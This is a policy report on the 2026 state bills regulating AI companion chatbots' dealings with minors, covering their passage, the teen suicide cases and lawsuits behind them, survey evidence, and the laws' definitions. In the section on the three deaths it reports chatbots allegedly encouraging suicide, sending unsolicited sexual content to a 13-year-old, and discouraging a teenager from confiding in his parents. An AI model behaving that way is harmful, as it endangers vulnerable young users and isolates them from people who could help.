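# The February 2026 State Bills on AI Chatbots and Minors

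## What did the six states propose, and what became of the bills?

In February 2026 legislators in Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Oklahoma, Oregon and Washington advanced eight bills on how AI chatbots may deal with children and teenagers. Republicans control three of the six legislatures and Democrats control the other three. Five bills became law between late March and mid-July, one in each state except Oklahoma. Oklahoma's two bills stalled in the state Senate, although nobody had voted against either on the floor, and a second Hawaii bill lapsed in the spring. As of early December 2026 only Hawaii's law is in force. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, and companies' duties under the Idaho and Iowa laws begin on 1 July 2027.

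A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. It may remember what a teenager told it last week, ask how an exam went, or play a fictional boyfriend. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), the Oregon and Washington legislatures saw serious risks of emotional dependency, manipulation and exposure to harmful content in such systems, particularly for minors. Sponsors cited the deaths of several teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Idaho and Iowa used a broader term in their laws, "conversational AI service", meaning a public AI service that mainly simulates human conversation.

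Most of the bills would require the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, to tell users that they are talking to software and to adopt a procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide. These rules generally protect adults as well as minors. For users under 18, these bills would also limit sexual material and design tricks meant to keep a child chatting.

### What "advanced" meant in February

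A state bill normally starts in a committee, which holds a hearing, often rewrites the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber for a vote. The other chamber then repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the wording, the first has to accept the changes or negotiate a common text, usually through a conference committee with members from both. The bill then goes to the governor. Washington's bill was awaiting the governor's decision when Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) wrote about it. He had 20 days to sign or veto it, and it would become law without his signature if he did neither.

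News reports in February described bills at very different stages as having "advanced". Iowa's Senate had passed its bill five days after a committee introduced it. Oregon's Senate and Washington's House had also passed theirs. Idaho's bill had cleared one committee on 20 February, but on 25 February senators put off a vote so that they could amend it. Committees in Hawaii and Oklahoma had approved their states' bills, which still needed votes to move to the other chamber.

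Some committees also approved bills but deliberately left them needing further work. A Hawaii committee gave SB 3001 an effective date of 1 July 2050, "to encourage further discussion", and later House drafts changed the date to the year 3000. An Oklahoma committee struck the title from SB 1521 on the day it approved the bill. A bill cannot become law there without a title, so the sponsor has to come back and restore it.

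| Bill | Step in February 2026 | Decisive floor votes | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa SF 2417 | Senate passed it, 24 February | Senate 48–0, 24 February; House unanimous, 15 April | Announced 3 May | 1 July 2026; duties apply from 1 July 2027 |
| Idaho S1297 | Senate committee approved it, 20 February; sent for amendment, 25 February | Senate 21–12, 19 March; House 54–12, 26 March | 31 March | 1 July 2027 |
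| Oregon SB 1546 | Senate passed it 26–1, 19 February | House 52–0, 4 March; Senate again 28–0, 5 March | 31 March | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | House passed it 69–28, 17 February | Senate 43–5, 6 March; House again 74–21, 11 March | 24 March | 1 January 2027 |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Two Senate committees approved it, 10 February | Senate 25–0 and House with no votes against, 6 May | 14 July | 14 July 2026 |
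| Hawaii HB 1782 | House committees approved it, 6 and 19 February | House with no votes against, 10 March; Senate 25–0 on a different text, 14 April | No | Lapsed |
| Oklahoma SB 1521 | Senate committee approved it, 19 February | Senate 43–0, 23 March; House 90–0 on a different text, 28 April | No | Lapsed |
| Oklahoma HB 3544 | House committees approved it, 19 and 26 February | House 96–0, 25 March; no Senate floor vote | No | Lapsed |

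### How five of the bills became law

Oregon was the fastest of the six states. According to FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *SB 1546* (2026), the bill was introduced on 2 February and received its final vote on 5 March. In those 31 days, it went through two committees, two rounds of amendments and three floor votes. One senator voted against it in February, but nobody did in March.

Washington legislators filed their bill early, in December 2025, at Governor Bob Ferguson's request. It also drew the most opposing votes. Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225* (2026) records 28 votes against it in the House in February and 21 in March, after the Senate amended it. Ferguson signed it on 24 March together with a second AI law, House Bill 1170. *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that the second law requires watermarks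 or metadata that make AI-altered content traceable.

Idaho was the most divided of the six states on the merits of its bill, at least by share of votes. More than a third of the senators voting opposed S1297, even after the whole Senate had sat as a committee to amend it. The House then suspended its rules and passed the bill on the same day that its committee reported it. Secondary sources disagree by a day on when it became law because the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026) page lists the governor's 31 March signature in an entry dated 1 April.

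Sources also differ by a day on when Iowa's bill passed. The House had been working on its own version, HF 2507, but members substituted the Senate's file and passed it on 15 April, according to the journal of the Iowa House (2026). The Iowa Senate (2026) entered the message in its own journal on 16 April, the date some trackers show. The House vote was unanimous, Government Technology's *Iowa Bill Restricting AI Chatbots Heads to Governor’s Desk* reported. Governor Kim Reynolds then signed the bill, which a staff brief from the Iowa Legislature calls the General Assembly's first law that directly addresses AI. LegiList's *SF 2417* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 July 2026 and an applicability date of 1 July 2027, so the act is already law but operators cannot yet violate it.

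Hawaii took the longest and rewrote its bill the most. When two Senate committees approved SB 3001 in February, it covered any "conversational artificial intelligence service". *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (Brestovansky, 2026) gives ChatGPT as an example. The committees' report, reproduced in Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026), noted concerns that the bill might face a constitutional challenge as a regulation of speech. The committees cut several provisions and changed an hourly reminder to users to one every three hours. In late April, the conference committee restored the one-hour interval for minors and narrowed the bill to "AI companions", a category that excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

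The second Hawaii bill, HB 1782, was a stricter bill on the same subject. As introduced, it let injured people sue and included a limited duty to check ages. The two chambers passed different versions, and the record in Civil Beat's *HB 1782* ends on 23 April, just after the House named its negotiators. By then the House draft of SB 3001 contained passages that match HB 1782 almost word for word, and four of the six House negotiators on HB 1782 were also negotiating SB 3001. The legislature had most likely decided to use one bill to address the subject. Governor Josh Green signed SB 3001 on 14 July, making it the last of the five bills to be signed. It was also the first of the five laws to bind anyone, because its text makes it effective on approval.

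### Why Oklahoma has no law

Oklahoma's bills had broad support. The Senate's technology committee unanimously approved SB 1521, by the Republican senator Warren Hamilton, on 19 February. KGOU's *Bill limiting AI access for minors advances from Senate tech committee* (2026) reported that each violation could bring a fine of up to $100,000, and quoted the Democratic minority leader, Julia Kirt, as saying that the state would have to act as long as Washington, D.C., did not. The full Senate adopted a substitute text on 23 March and passed it 43–0. A House committee rewrote the bill again, and the House passed its version 90–0 on 28 April.

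The Senate still had to accept the House's changes or ask for a conference. It read the amendments on 29 April, which left about a month to vote, because the state constitution requires the regular session to end by the last Friday in May. PRIA's bill tracker, *Oklahoma SB 1521* (2026), shows no action after that reading. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists the bill as failed.

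HB 3544 stopped one stage earlier, without a vote on the Senate floor. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Cody Maynard, wanted to keep minors away from human-like chatbots altogether. The House passed the bill 96–0. A Senate committee approved it on 16 April and struck its title, and on 21 April it joined the list of measures ready for the Senate floor, according to PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3544* (2026).

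The only explanation from anyone involved is Maynard's, and it gives little detail. He told Oklahoma Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, that all three of the AI bills he filed in 2026 "got caught up in the Senate this year", as did a lot of other bills. HPPR published the story as *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*. The headline includes another possible cause, President Trump's executive order discouraging state AI laws, but Maynard saw no conflict with the order because it makes an exception for measures that protect children.

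Business opposition may partly explain the outcome. In March the State Chamber's news outlet, Oklahoma Business Voice, published *Mitchell warns AI‑chatbot bills could disrupt Oklahoma business, raise legal risks* (2026), in which the researcher Madeline Mitchell argued that HB 3544 would burden companies broadly. But she applauded SB 1521 in the same analysis, and it failed as well. The Senate was also willing to pass AI legislation, including a bill on AI in public schools by the Republican senator Ally Seifried, which the governor signed on 12 May. The chatbot bills may have failed simply because the legislative calendar was crowded.

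Both bills lapsed when the session ended, and a sponsor will have to file a new one in 2027. Hamilton has already begun preparing for a new bill by requesting an interim study, a hearing between sessions where Oklahoma legislators question witnesses but don't vote on a bill. The Oklahoma Senate's *Interim Studies* (2026) lists his study on the "Impact of AI Social Companion Use on Minors", which the technology committee held on 14 September.

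An unreviewed automatic transcript, Red Tape Recordings' *Technology and Telecommunications 2nd REVISED* (2026), records the opening. Hamilton told members that the study could extend beyond social companions if other products turned out to need attention. He said its purpose was to protect children while respecting constitutional rights, and he thanked a Democratic colleague, Senator Hicks, for taking part in what he called a human issue and not a political one. His two invited speakers were Ryan Montgomery, who works in cybersecurity and whom Hamilton introduced as an ethical hacker, and Jay Paul Gumm of a state child advocacy institute. Montgomery began by describing a website he had discovered where adults discussed abusing children. That danger is real but differs from the danger of a chatbot that a lonely teenager confides in, and a bill aimed at both would look quite unlike the two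 that lapsed in the spring.

### Most of the bills did not require age verification

Since the bills concern minors, it is easy to assume that they would force companies to check everybody's age. Oklahoma's would have. The Frontier, an Oklahoma newsroom, described SB 1521 as requiring age verification and barring minors from certain AI companions, and HB 3544 combined its ban with a requirement to certify ages. (Both chambers later replaced the text of SB 1521. The title of the last version lists disclosures and "preventative measures for minor account holders", with no mention of an age check.)

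None of the five enacted laws contains such a requirement. Their duties towards minors depend on what the operator already knows. The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417*, for example, defines a minor as someone the operator "knows is, or is reasonably certain is", under 18, so a fifteen-year-old falls outside the definition if the company has no reason to suspect their age. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, stating in its findings that AI regulation should avoid mandatory collection of identity documents for age verification. Another Hawaii bill, HB 1782, would have called for proportionate age checks where a system posed a material risk of harm, but the legislature did not finish passing it.

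### The New York and California models

The 2026 bills took much of their content from two earlier laws. New York's took effect in November 2025 and was the first in the country to deal specifically with AI companions. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also remind users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. These duties are the same regardless of the user's age.

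California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, kept those two ideas and added rules for minors. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must publish their suicide protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A person harmed by a violation can sue.

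The states often copied California's law almost word for word. Washington's definition of an AI companion chatbot follows California's, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) points out. Iowa's act repeats the three-hour interval and California's two rules on sexual content. Hawaii's has the same two rules and an annual count of crisis referrals. The first draft of SB 3001 also included a version of California's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but the Senate committees deleted it in February. The committees said they made their amendments partly for parity with other states that had adopted similar laws.

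The states did not copy all of SB 243. Oregon and Washington kept the right to sue, while Iowa and Hawaii expressly ruled it out. The states also added provisions that SB 243 lacks. For instance, the Iowa and Hawaii bills forbid operators to give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, a technique also used in slot machines.

### The spread to other states

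Chatbot bills were also advancing outside the six states. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), which covers the last week of February, reports that bills passed a chamber in Arizona as well as Iowa, and left committees in Georgia, Illinois and New York as well as Oregon and Washington. In Florida, a broader AI bill with chatbot provisions was waiting for a Senate vote when word came that the House would not consider it.

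Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. New York and California passed theirs before 2026. The other ten are the five states covered here plus Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Nebraska and Rhode Island. All twelve laws require disclosure and a suicide protocol, the core of New York's law. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also impose special duties towards minors, as California's did. Only Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia's requirement is proportional to the risk of sexually explicit content.

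Twelve states was still the latest published count in early December. Most legislatures had finished for the year before September and will not meet again until January, so few states could have been added in the autumn. Public Citizen lists a second New York law, enacted in 2026, that bans AI companions for minors on social media platforms. It also lists two more New York bills that passed both chambers, one on manipulative features and one on chatbots in toys. New York is already among the twelve, so these measures do not change the count.

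Tobey and his co-authors do not count laws that deal only with chatbots offering mental health care. At least eight states have passed such laws, including Utah, Illinois and Nevada. Of the twelve included in the count, the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine begin to apply during 2027.

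## What harms were lawmakers responding to, and how strong is the evidence?

Sponsors argued for the chatbot bills mainly by citing individual deaths. KGOU reported that Warren Hamilton named two teenagers who had killed themselves, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, when he presented SB 1521 to an Oklahoma Senate committee in February. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) quotes Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's HB 2225, as saying that lives were being lost and that the state could not wait for Congress. Steve Padilla, who sponsored the California law that other states copied, told Tulfo and Liu that Raine's death had made the issue personal.

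The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) includes findings that list the lawmakers' concerns: chatbots that simulate affection, design features that prolong use, minors who rely on chatbots in a crisis, and exposure to sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. The lawmakers refer to news reports, academic research and investigations without naming any. The only case they name concerns social media. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children.

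The deaths are evidence of what a chatbot can say to one vulnerable teenager. Researchers know much less about whether chatbots make teenagers in general worse off.

### The three deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after an extended relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people create AI characters and talk to them. His parents allege that the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). The family also said that it encouraged him to kill himself. Some retellings stated this allegation as fact, including KGOU's story on the Oklahoma hearing, which described Setzer as "convinced" by the chatbot. The family's lawsuit ended before any court decided whether the allegation was true.

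Juliana Peralta was 13 when she began talking to Character.AI's chatbots in 2023, and she died by suicide that November. Her case has the strongest public documentation of the three because police forensically analyzed her phone. NPR reports that the chat logs showed the bots introducing sexual content she had not invited. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, says Juliana at first gave replies such as "I'd like it if you stopped" and eventually began to reciprocate. Juliana later confided in another chatbot about severe mental health problems, which Montoya believes came largely from shame over the earlier conversations. The sexual messages are documented, but Montoya's explanation of their effect is an inference, though a plausible one given the logs.

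Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been confiding in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion chatbot. His parents allege that it "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death, according to their lawyers' press release, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (Tech Justice Law, 2025). His father told Congress that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from sharing his suicidal thoughts with his parents and had offered to write a suicide note.

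Chat logs can establish what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened to the same teenager without it, which is what a wrongful death claim depends on. JURIST reported that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, and Juliana told a chatbot that she was too. A chatbot may still have made matters much worse for a child who was already unwell. Proving that in court would require evidence about the child's whole life, and none of the three cases has gone to trial.

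### The settlements and the pending lawsuits

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. A filing of 7 January 2026 shows that she had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreements as settlements "in principle". The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). By September, NPR was reporting that both Setzer's family and the Montoyas had settled.

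These settlements are weak evidence of who was right. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial over a child's death. The settlements also mean that no jury will decide whether Character.AI's design was defective in Setzer's or Juliana's case.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, and the case is still open. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product and also claims negligence, failure to warn and wrongful death. OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but, the family says, chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services,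 according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The Superior Court of California (2026) lists Raine among the ChatGPT cases that a judge considered together at a hearing on 30 January. He ordered the cases coordinated so that one judge can handle the evidence and legal questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of such suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.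 The Oregon and Washington laws will therefore probably take effect before any jury hears the Raine case.

NPR reviewed court records in September 2026 and found at least 75 lawsuits nationwide against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots. Many involve children, but one concerns a 36-year-old man who died after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more complaints that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. One is over the collection of children's data. Another concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Eight came from state attorneys general, including those of Idaho and Iowa, where chatbot laws do not bind companies until July 2027. The attorneys general mainly argue that OpenAI told the public its products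 were safe when they were harmful.

In January, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, and in June, Florida became the first to sue OpenAI. But the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common the harm is, because it also depends on publicity and on how many families find a lawyer.

### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. Pew Research Center published its latest detailed figures on 24 February 2026, the day Iowa's Senate passed its bill. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds use chatbots and about three in ten use them daily. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, reports that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds have used one.

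The same group also surveyed 1,211 young people about using AI in their free time. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 47% of teenagers do so at least weekly. More than a third of 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13.

In surveys from the past year or so, the share of young people who said they use chatbots for company or comfort ranged from about one in ten to nearly three in five. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention nonprofit, surveyed students in schools enrolled in its programmes. ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* reports a survey of adolescents and young adults by RAND, a research institute. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an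 international survey by the polling company Gallup and a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital.

| Source | Respondents | Use of AI in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Same | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| ICT&health | Adolescents and young adults | Used a chatbot for advice when sad, anxious, angry or stressed | 19.1% |
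| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
| Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, published November 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US middle and high school students, October 2025 to April 2026 | Talked to AI for companionship | More than 10% |
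| The Jed Foundation | Same | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. Pew asked teenagers what they had used chatbots for, so its 12% covers those who sought support. The Jed Foundation's highest figure covers students who used AI when they felt bad, which could include a student who was stressed about a chemistry test and asked for help with chemistry. Only about a tenth of the same students talked to AI for companionship. The surveys also covered different ages.

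An older and much higher figure also circulated in the debate. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, including those who had tried one only once. The survey covered 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025, and over half used companions at least a few times a month, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. About one in three had turned to chatbots for social interaction and emotional support, which is close to the later Common Sense figure.

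A reasonable estimate is that between an eighth and a third of American teenagers have sought emotional support from a chatbot. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another national survey, by the Rithm Project, which found that 18% of teenagers use AI for personal and relational support. The share is probably rising. RAND's 19.1% compares with 13% a year earlier in a similar survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*.

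Far fewer young AI users discuss feelings or personal problems with AI regularly. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 13% did so at least weekly, including 5% who did so daily. Asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of all the children surveyed chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% chose a chatbot. The children who turn to chatbots first are therefore disproportionately from the less happy group that legislators worry about.

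### How often chatbots produce harmful replies

Child safety groups had begun testing the products before lawmakers took up the deaths. Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and concluded that all three posed "unacceptable risks" to users under 18. Its *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) summarises the findings: the systems easily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and advice that could be deadly if followed. The group recommended that no minor use AI companions.

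A rating like this shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use, since testers try prompts that many teenagers never would. Teenagers' own reports are more useful for estimating that. In its March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked 823 young chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Seventeen percent said yes, including 8% who said it had happened more than once. Only a third of those affected had told a trusted adult about the most recent time.

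That 17% could overstate or understate serious harm. The question lets each child decide what was not okay, so a crude joke counts as much as sexual grooming. But a lonely 12-year-old may not see anything wrong with flattery or emotional pressure from a chatbot. Because few children told an adult, parents and schools are unlikely to notice most of these incidents, whatever their severity.

Companies have changed their products since the earliest cases. Character.AI told Tulfo and Liu that it removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025. By February 2026, both Character.AI and Meta had barred minors from their AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The assessment of Character.AI therefore describes a service that teenagers are no longer supposed to be able to use. How much this protects them depends on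 whether the company can tell who is a teenager. Many 9-year-olds already use chatbots meant for people over 13, which suggests that age limits may not keep minors out. ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, is the AI that young people most often say they use most.

### Loneliness, dependence and mental health

Several large surveys have found that young people who use AI more, or use it for emotional support, are worse off on average. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users were only slightly less happy, rating their lives 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

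But these figures cover all kinds of AI, including search summaries and writing assistants, so a daily user may be a child who does a lot of homework with it. Monthly users, at 44%, were also considerably lonelier than children who rarely or never used AI, so about half of the gap appears among children who use AI only a few times a month. If chatbots caused loneliness by replacing friends, one would expect most of the gap to appear among the heaviest users. Age may also explain some of the gap, since older teenagers use AI more and may be lonelier than 9-year-olds.

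The Jed Foundation's survey is more relevant to the bills because it distinguished between uses of AI. Students who used it for emotional support, for companionship or when experiencing difficult emotions had poorer mental health, were lonelier and had more of a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The foundation's July summary does not give the size of these links. The survey's sample is large but comes from 21 schools and districts that had joined the foundation's mental health programmes, so it may not represent the country.

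Dependence is harder to assess because there is no agreed threshold for it. One in five young AI users told Common Sense Media that a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard. Among daily users, 42% said so, including 11% who said "very hard". In the group's other survey, only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube. Most teenagers seem less attached to chatbots than to video, but these surveys are weak evidence about the minority who have an intense relationship with a single AI character.

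All of these surveys measured AI use and wellbeing at about the same time, so at least three explanations fit the results. Chatbots may make teenagers lonelier or more distressed, teenagers who are already distressed may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as conflict at home, may lead to both. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the data could not show the direction of the link (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Common Sense Media and Gallup's researchers give the same warning about their own results.

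Distress probably often comes before AI use. Surgo Health, a health research organisation, and the Jed Foundation surveyed over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports that respondents were two to three times more likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know they could get professional help. Of those who had used AI this way, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in.

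*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that, in Gallup's results, young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits. An unsafe home may make a teenager lonely and also leave them with nobody but a chatbot to tell about it.

None of this rules out harm from the chatbot itself. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health may seek out AI, and that using it may then aggravate their problems. Researchers could test this by following the same teenagers for years and checking whether changes in chatbot use come before changes in mood. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, because chance would decide who used the chatbot and the groups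 would otherwise be alike. But assigning distressed 14-year-olds to an AI companion would raise serious ethical problems. Trials with adults are easier to justify, but adolescents may respond differently.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Puresource News, summarising RAND's survey, reports that the vast majority of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful, although about 63% had told nobody they were using AI this way. RAND's researchers suspect that many use chatbots because therapists are scarce and expensive. In 2024, 15% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode, and 40% of those received no treatment, so for many of them the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all.

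Chatbots also sometimes direct young people to human help. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support, rising to 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. Forty percent of young AI users had practised conversations or social skills with it, and those who found it hard to make friends were more likely to have done so.

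The benefits may not last, though. Research by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, described in the foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, found that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was part of a wider system of support.

The evidence of benefit has a similar weakness to the evidence of harm. People usually seek help when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better a few days later anyway, so users can credit a chatbot with an improvement it did not cause. A teenager may also find a reply helpful because it was agreeable. Without a comparison group, the surveys cannot show whether the 19% who sought advice ended up better or worse off than they would have been without it.

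### Which parts of the bills the evidence supports

Some of the bills' requirements can be justified without resolving the causal question. Juliana Peralta's chat logs and Common Sense Media's assessment show that companion chatbots have produced sexual material for a child and given dangerous advice, and the 17% figure suggests that unsuitable replies are not extremely rare. These failures are serious even if most teenagers who use chatbots come to no harm, so a legislator can reasonably want limits on sexual content and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Regulators likewise act on a dangerous toy without first proving that toys harm children on average.

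The evidence is weaker for rules against features that encourage dependence, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. Surveys show that some young people would find it hard to give up AI, but not that a particular design feature is the reason. To support such rules, Hawaii's legislators relied partly on an analogy with social media, where the New Mexico jury had just ruled against Meta, but the analogy, though plausible, is not evidence about chatbots.

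No one has shown that chatbots are causing a general decline in teenagers' mental health. The average effect could be harmful, beneficial or close to zero, and the effect could easily differ between teenagers who have friends and those who have nobody else to talk to. This uncertainty matters most for proposals to ban minors from using companion chatbots, because a ban would also take away any help that isolated teenagers are getting from them.

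## Which chatbots do the laws cover, and who shaped the definitions?

The five enacted laws define the products they cover in three different ways, and a company has duties only if its product fits the definition. All five almost certainly cover a romantic character on Character.AI. ChatGPT probably falls under the Idaho, Iowa and Washington laws but may fall outside Oregon's and Hawaii's, even though sponsors of chatbot bills have repeatedly cited the death of Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user. Idaho and Iowa exempt a chatbot that is a feature of another product, such as an assistant inside a messaging app.

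Technology companies lobbied over the wording of these definitions, and several states' bills used nearly identical language. Google asked Hawaii's legislators in writing to exclude chatbots built into other products. In September 2026, NPR published an investigation headlined *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

### What each definition requires

The Idaho and Iowa laws define chatbots by what the software mainly does. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) covers AI software that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The Iowa Legislature instead requires that simulating conversation be the software's "primary purpose". A court would probably reject an argument by OpenAI that ChatGPT falls outside Iowa's wording because it exists to answer questions and do work, with conversation only the means.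 Most chatbots could avoid the law with that argument, and legislators would then have had little reason to write separate exemptions for narrow tools and sales assistants.

Oregon and Hawaii cover only systems built to act as companions. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) applies to AI designed to simulate a sustained "platonic, intimate or romantic relationship or companionship" with a user. The Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) has a shorter version of the same test, which both states share with New York's 2025 law. A system is covered only if it remembers earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asks unprompted questions about emotional subjects, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

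The requirement that the chatbot ask unprompted questions is the hardest to meet. A chatbot could discuss a girl's break-up with her every night for a month and fall outside the definition if it only answered what she wrote. Borderline cases will be common. Asking whether she still feels lonely when she writes that she got a B in chemistry would probably count, because the question goes beyond a direct reply, but asking why she feels lonely when she has just said so probably would not.

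Washington's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This applies even if the company did not design it as a companion and the chatbot does not raise emotional subjects itself. The bill does not define "relationship". A chatbot with a memory can probably sustain one with a user who wants it, so the definition covers many general-purpose assistants.

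### The exemptions

A broad definition needs exemptions to avoid covering tools such as parcel-tracking bots. Hawaii's law has none because its definition already excludes most such tools. The other four laws have different lists of exemptions.

| Type of product | Idaho | Iowa | Oregon | Washington | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Exempt | Exempt if mainly for helping customers buy | Exempt if its sole purpose | Exempt with conditions | No exemption |
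| Video game chatbot | Exempt if it keeps to the game | No separate exemption | Exempt if it keeps to the game | Exempt if it keeps to the game | No exemption |
| Voice assistant | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if a stand-alone device | Exempt with conditions | No exemption |
| Narrow topic | Exempt | Exempt | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| Education | No separate exemption | No separate exemption | Exempt if its sole purpose | Exempt | No exemption |
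| Feature of another product | Exempt | Exempt | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |

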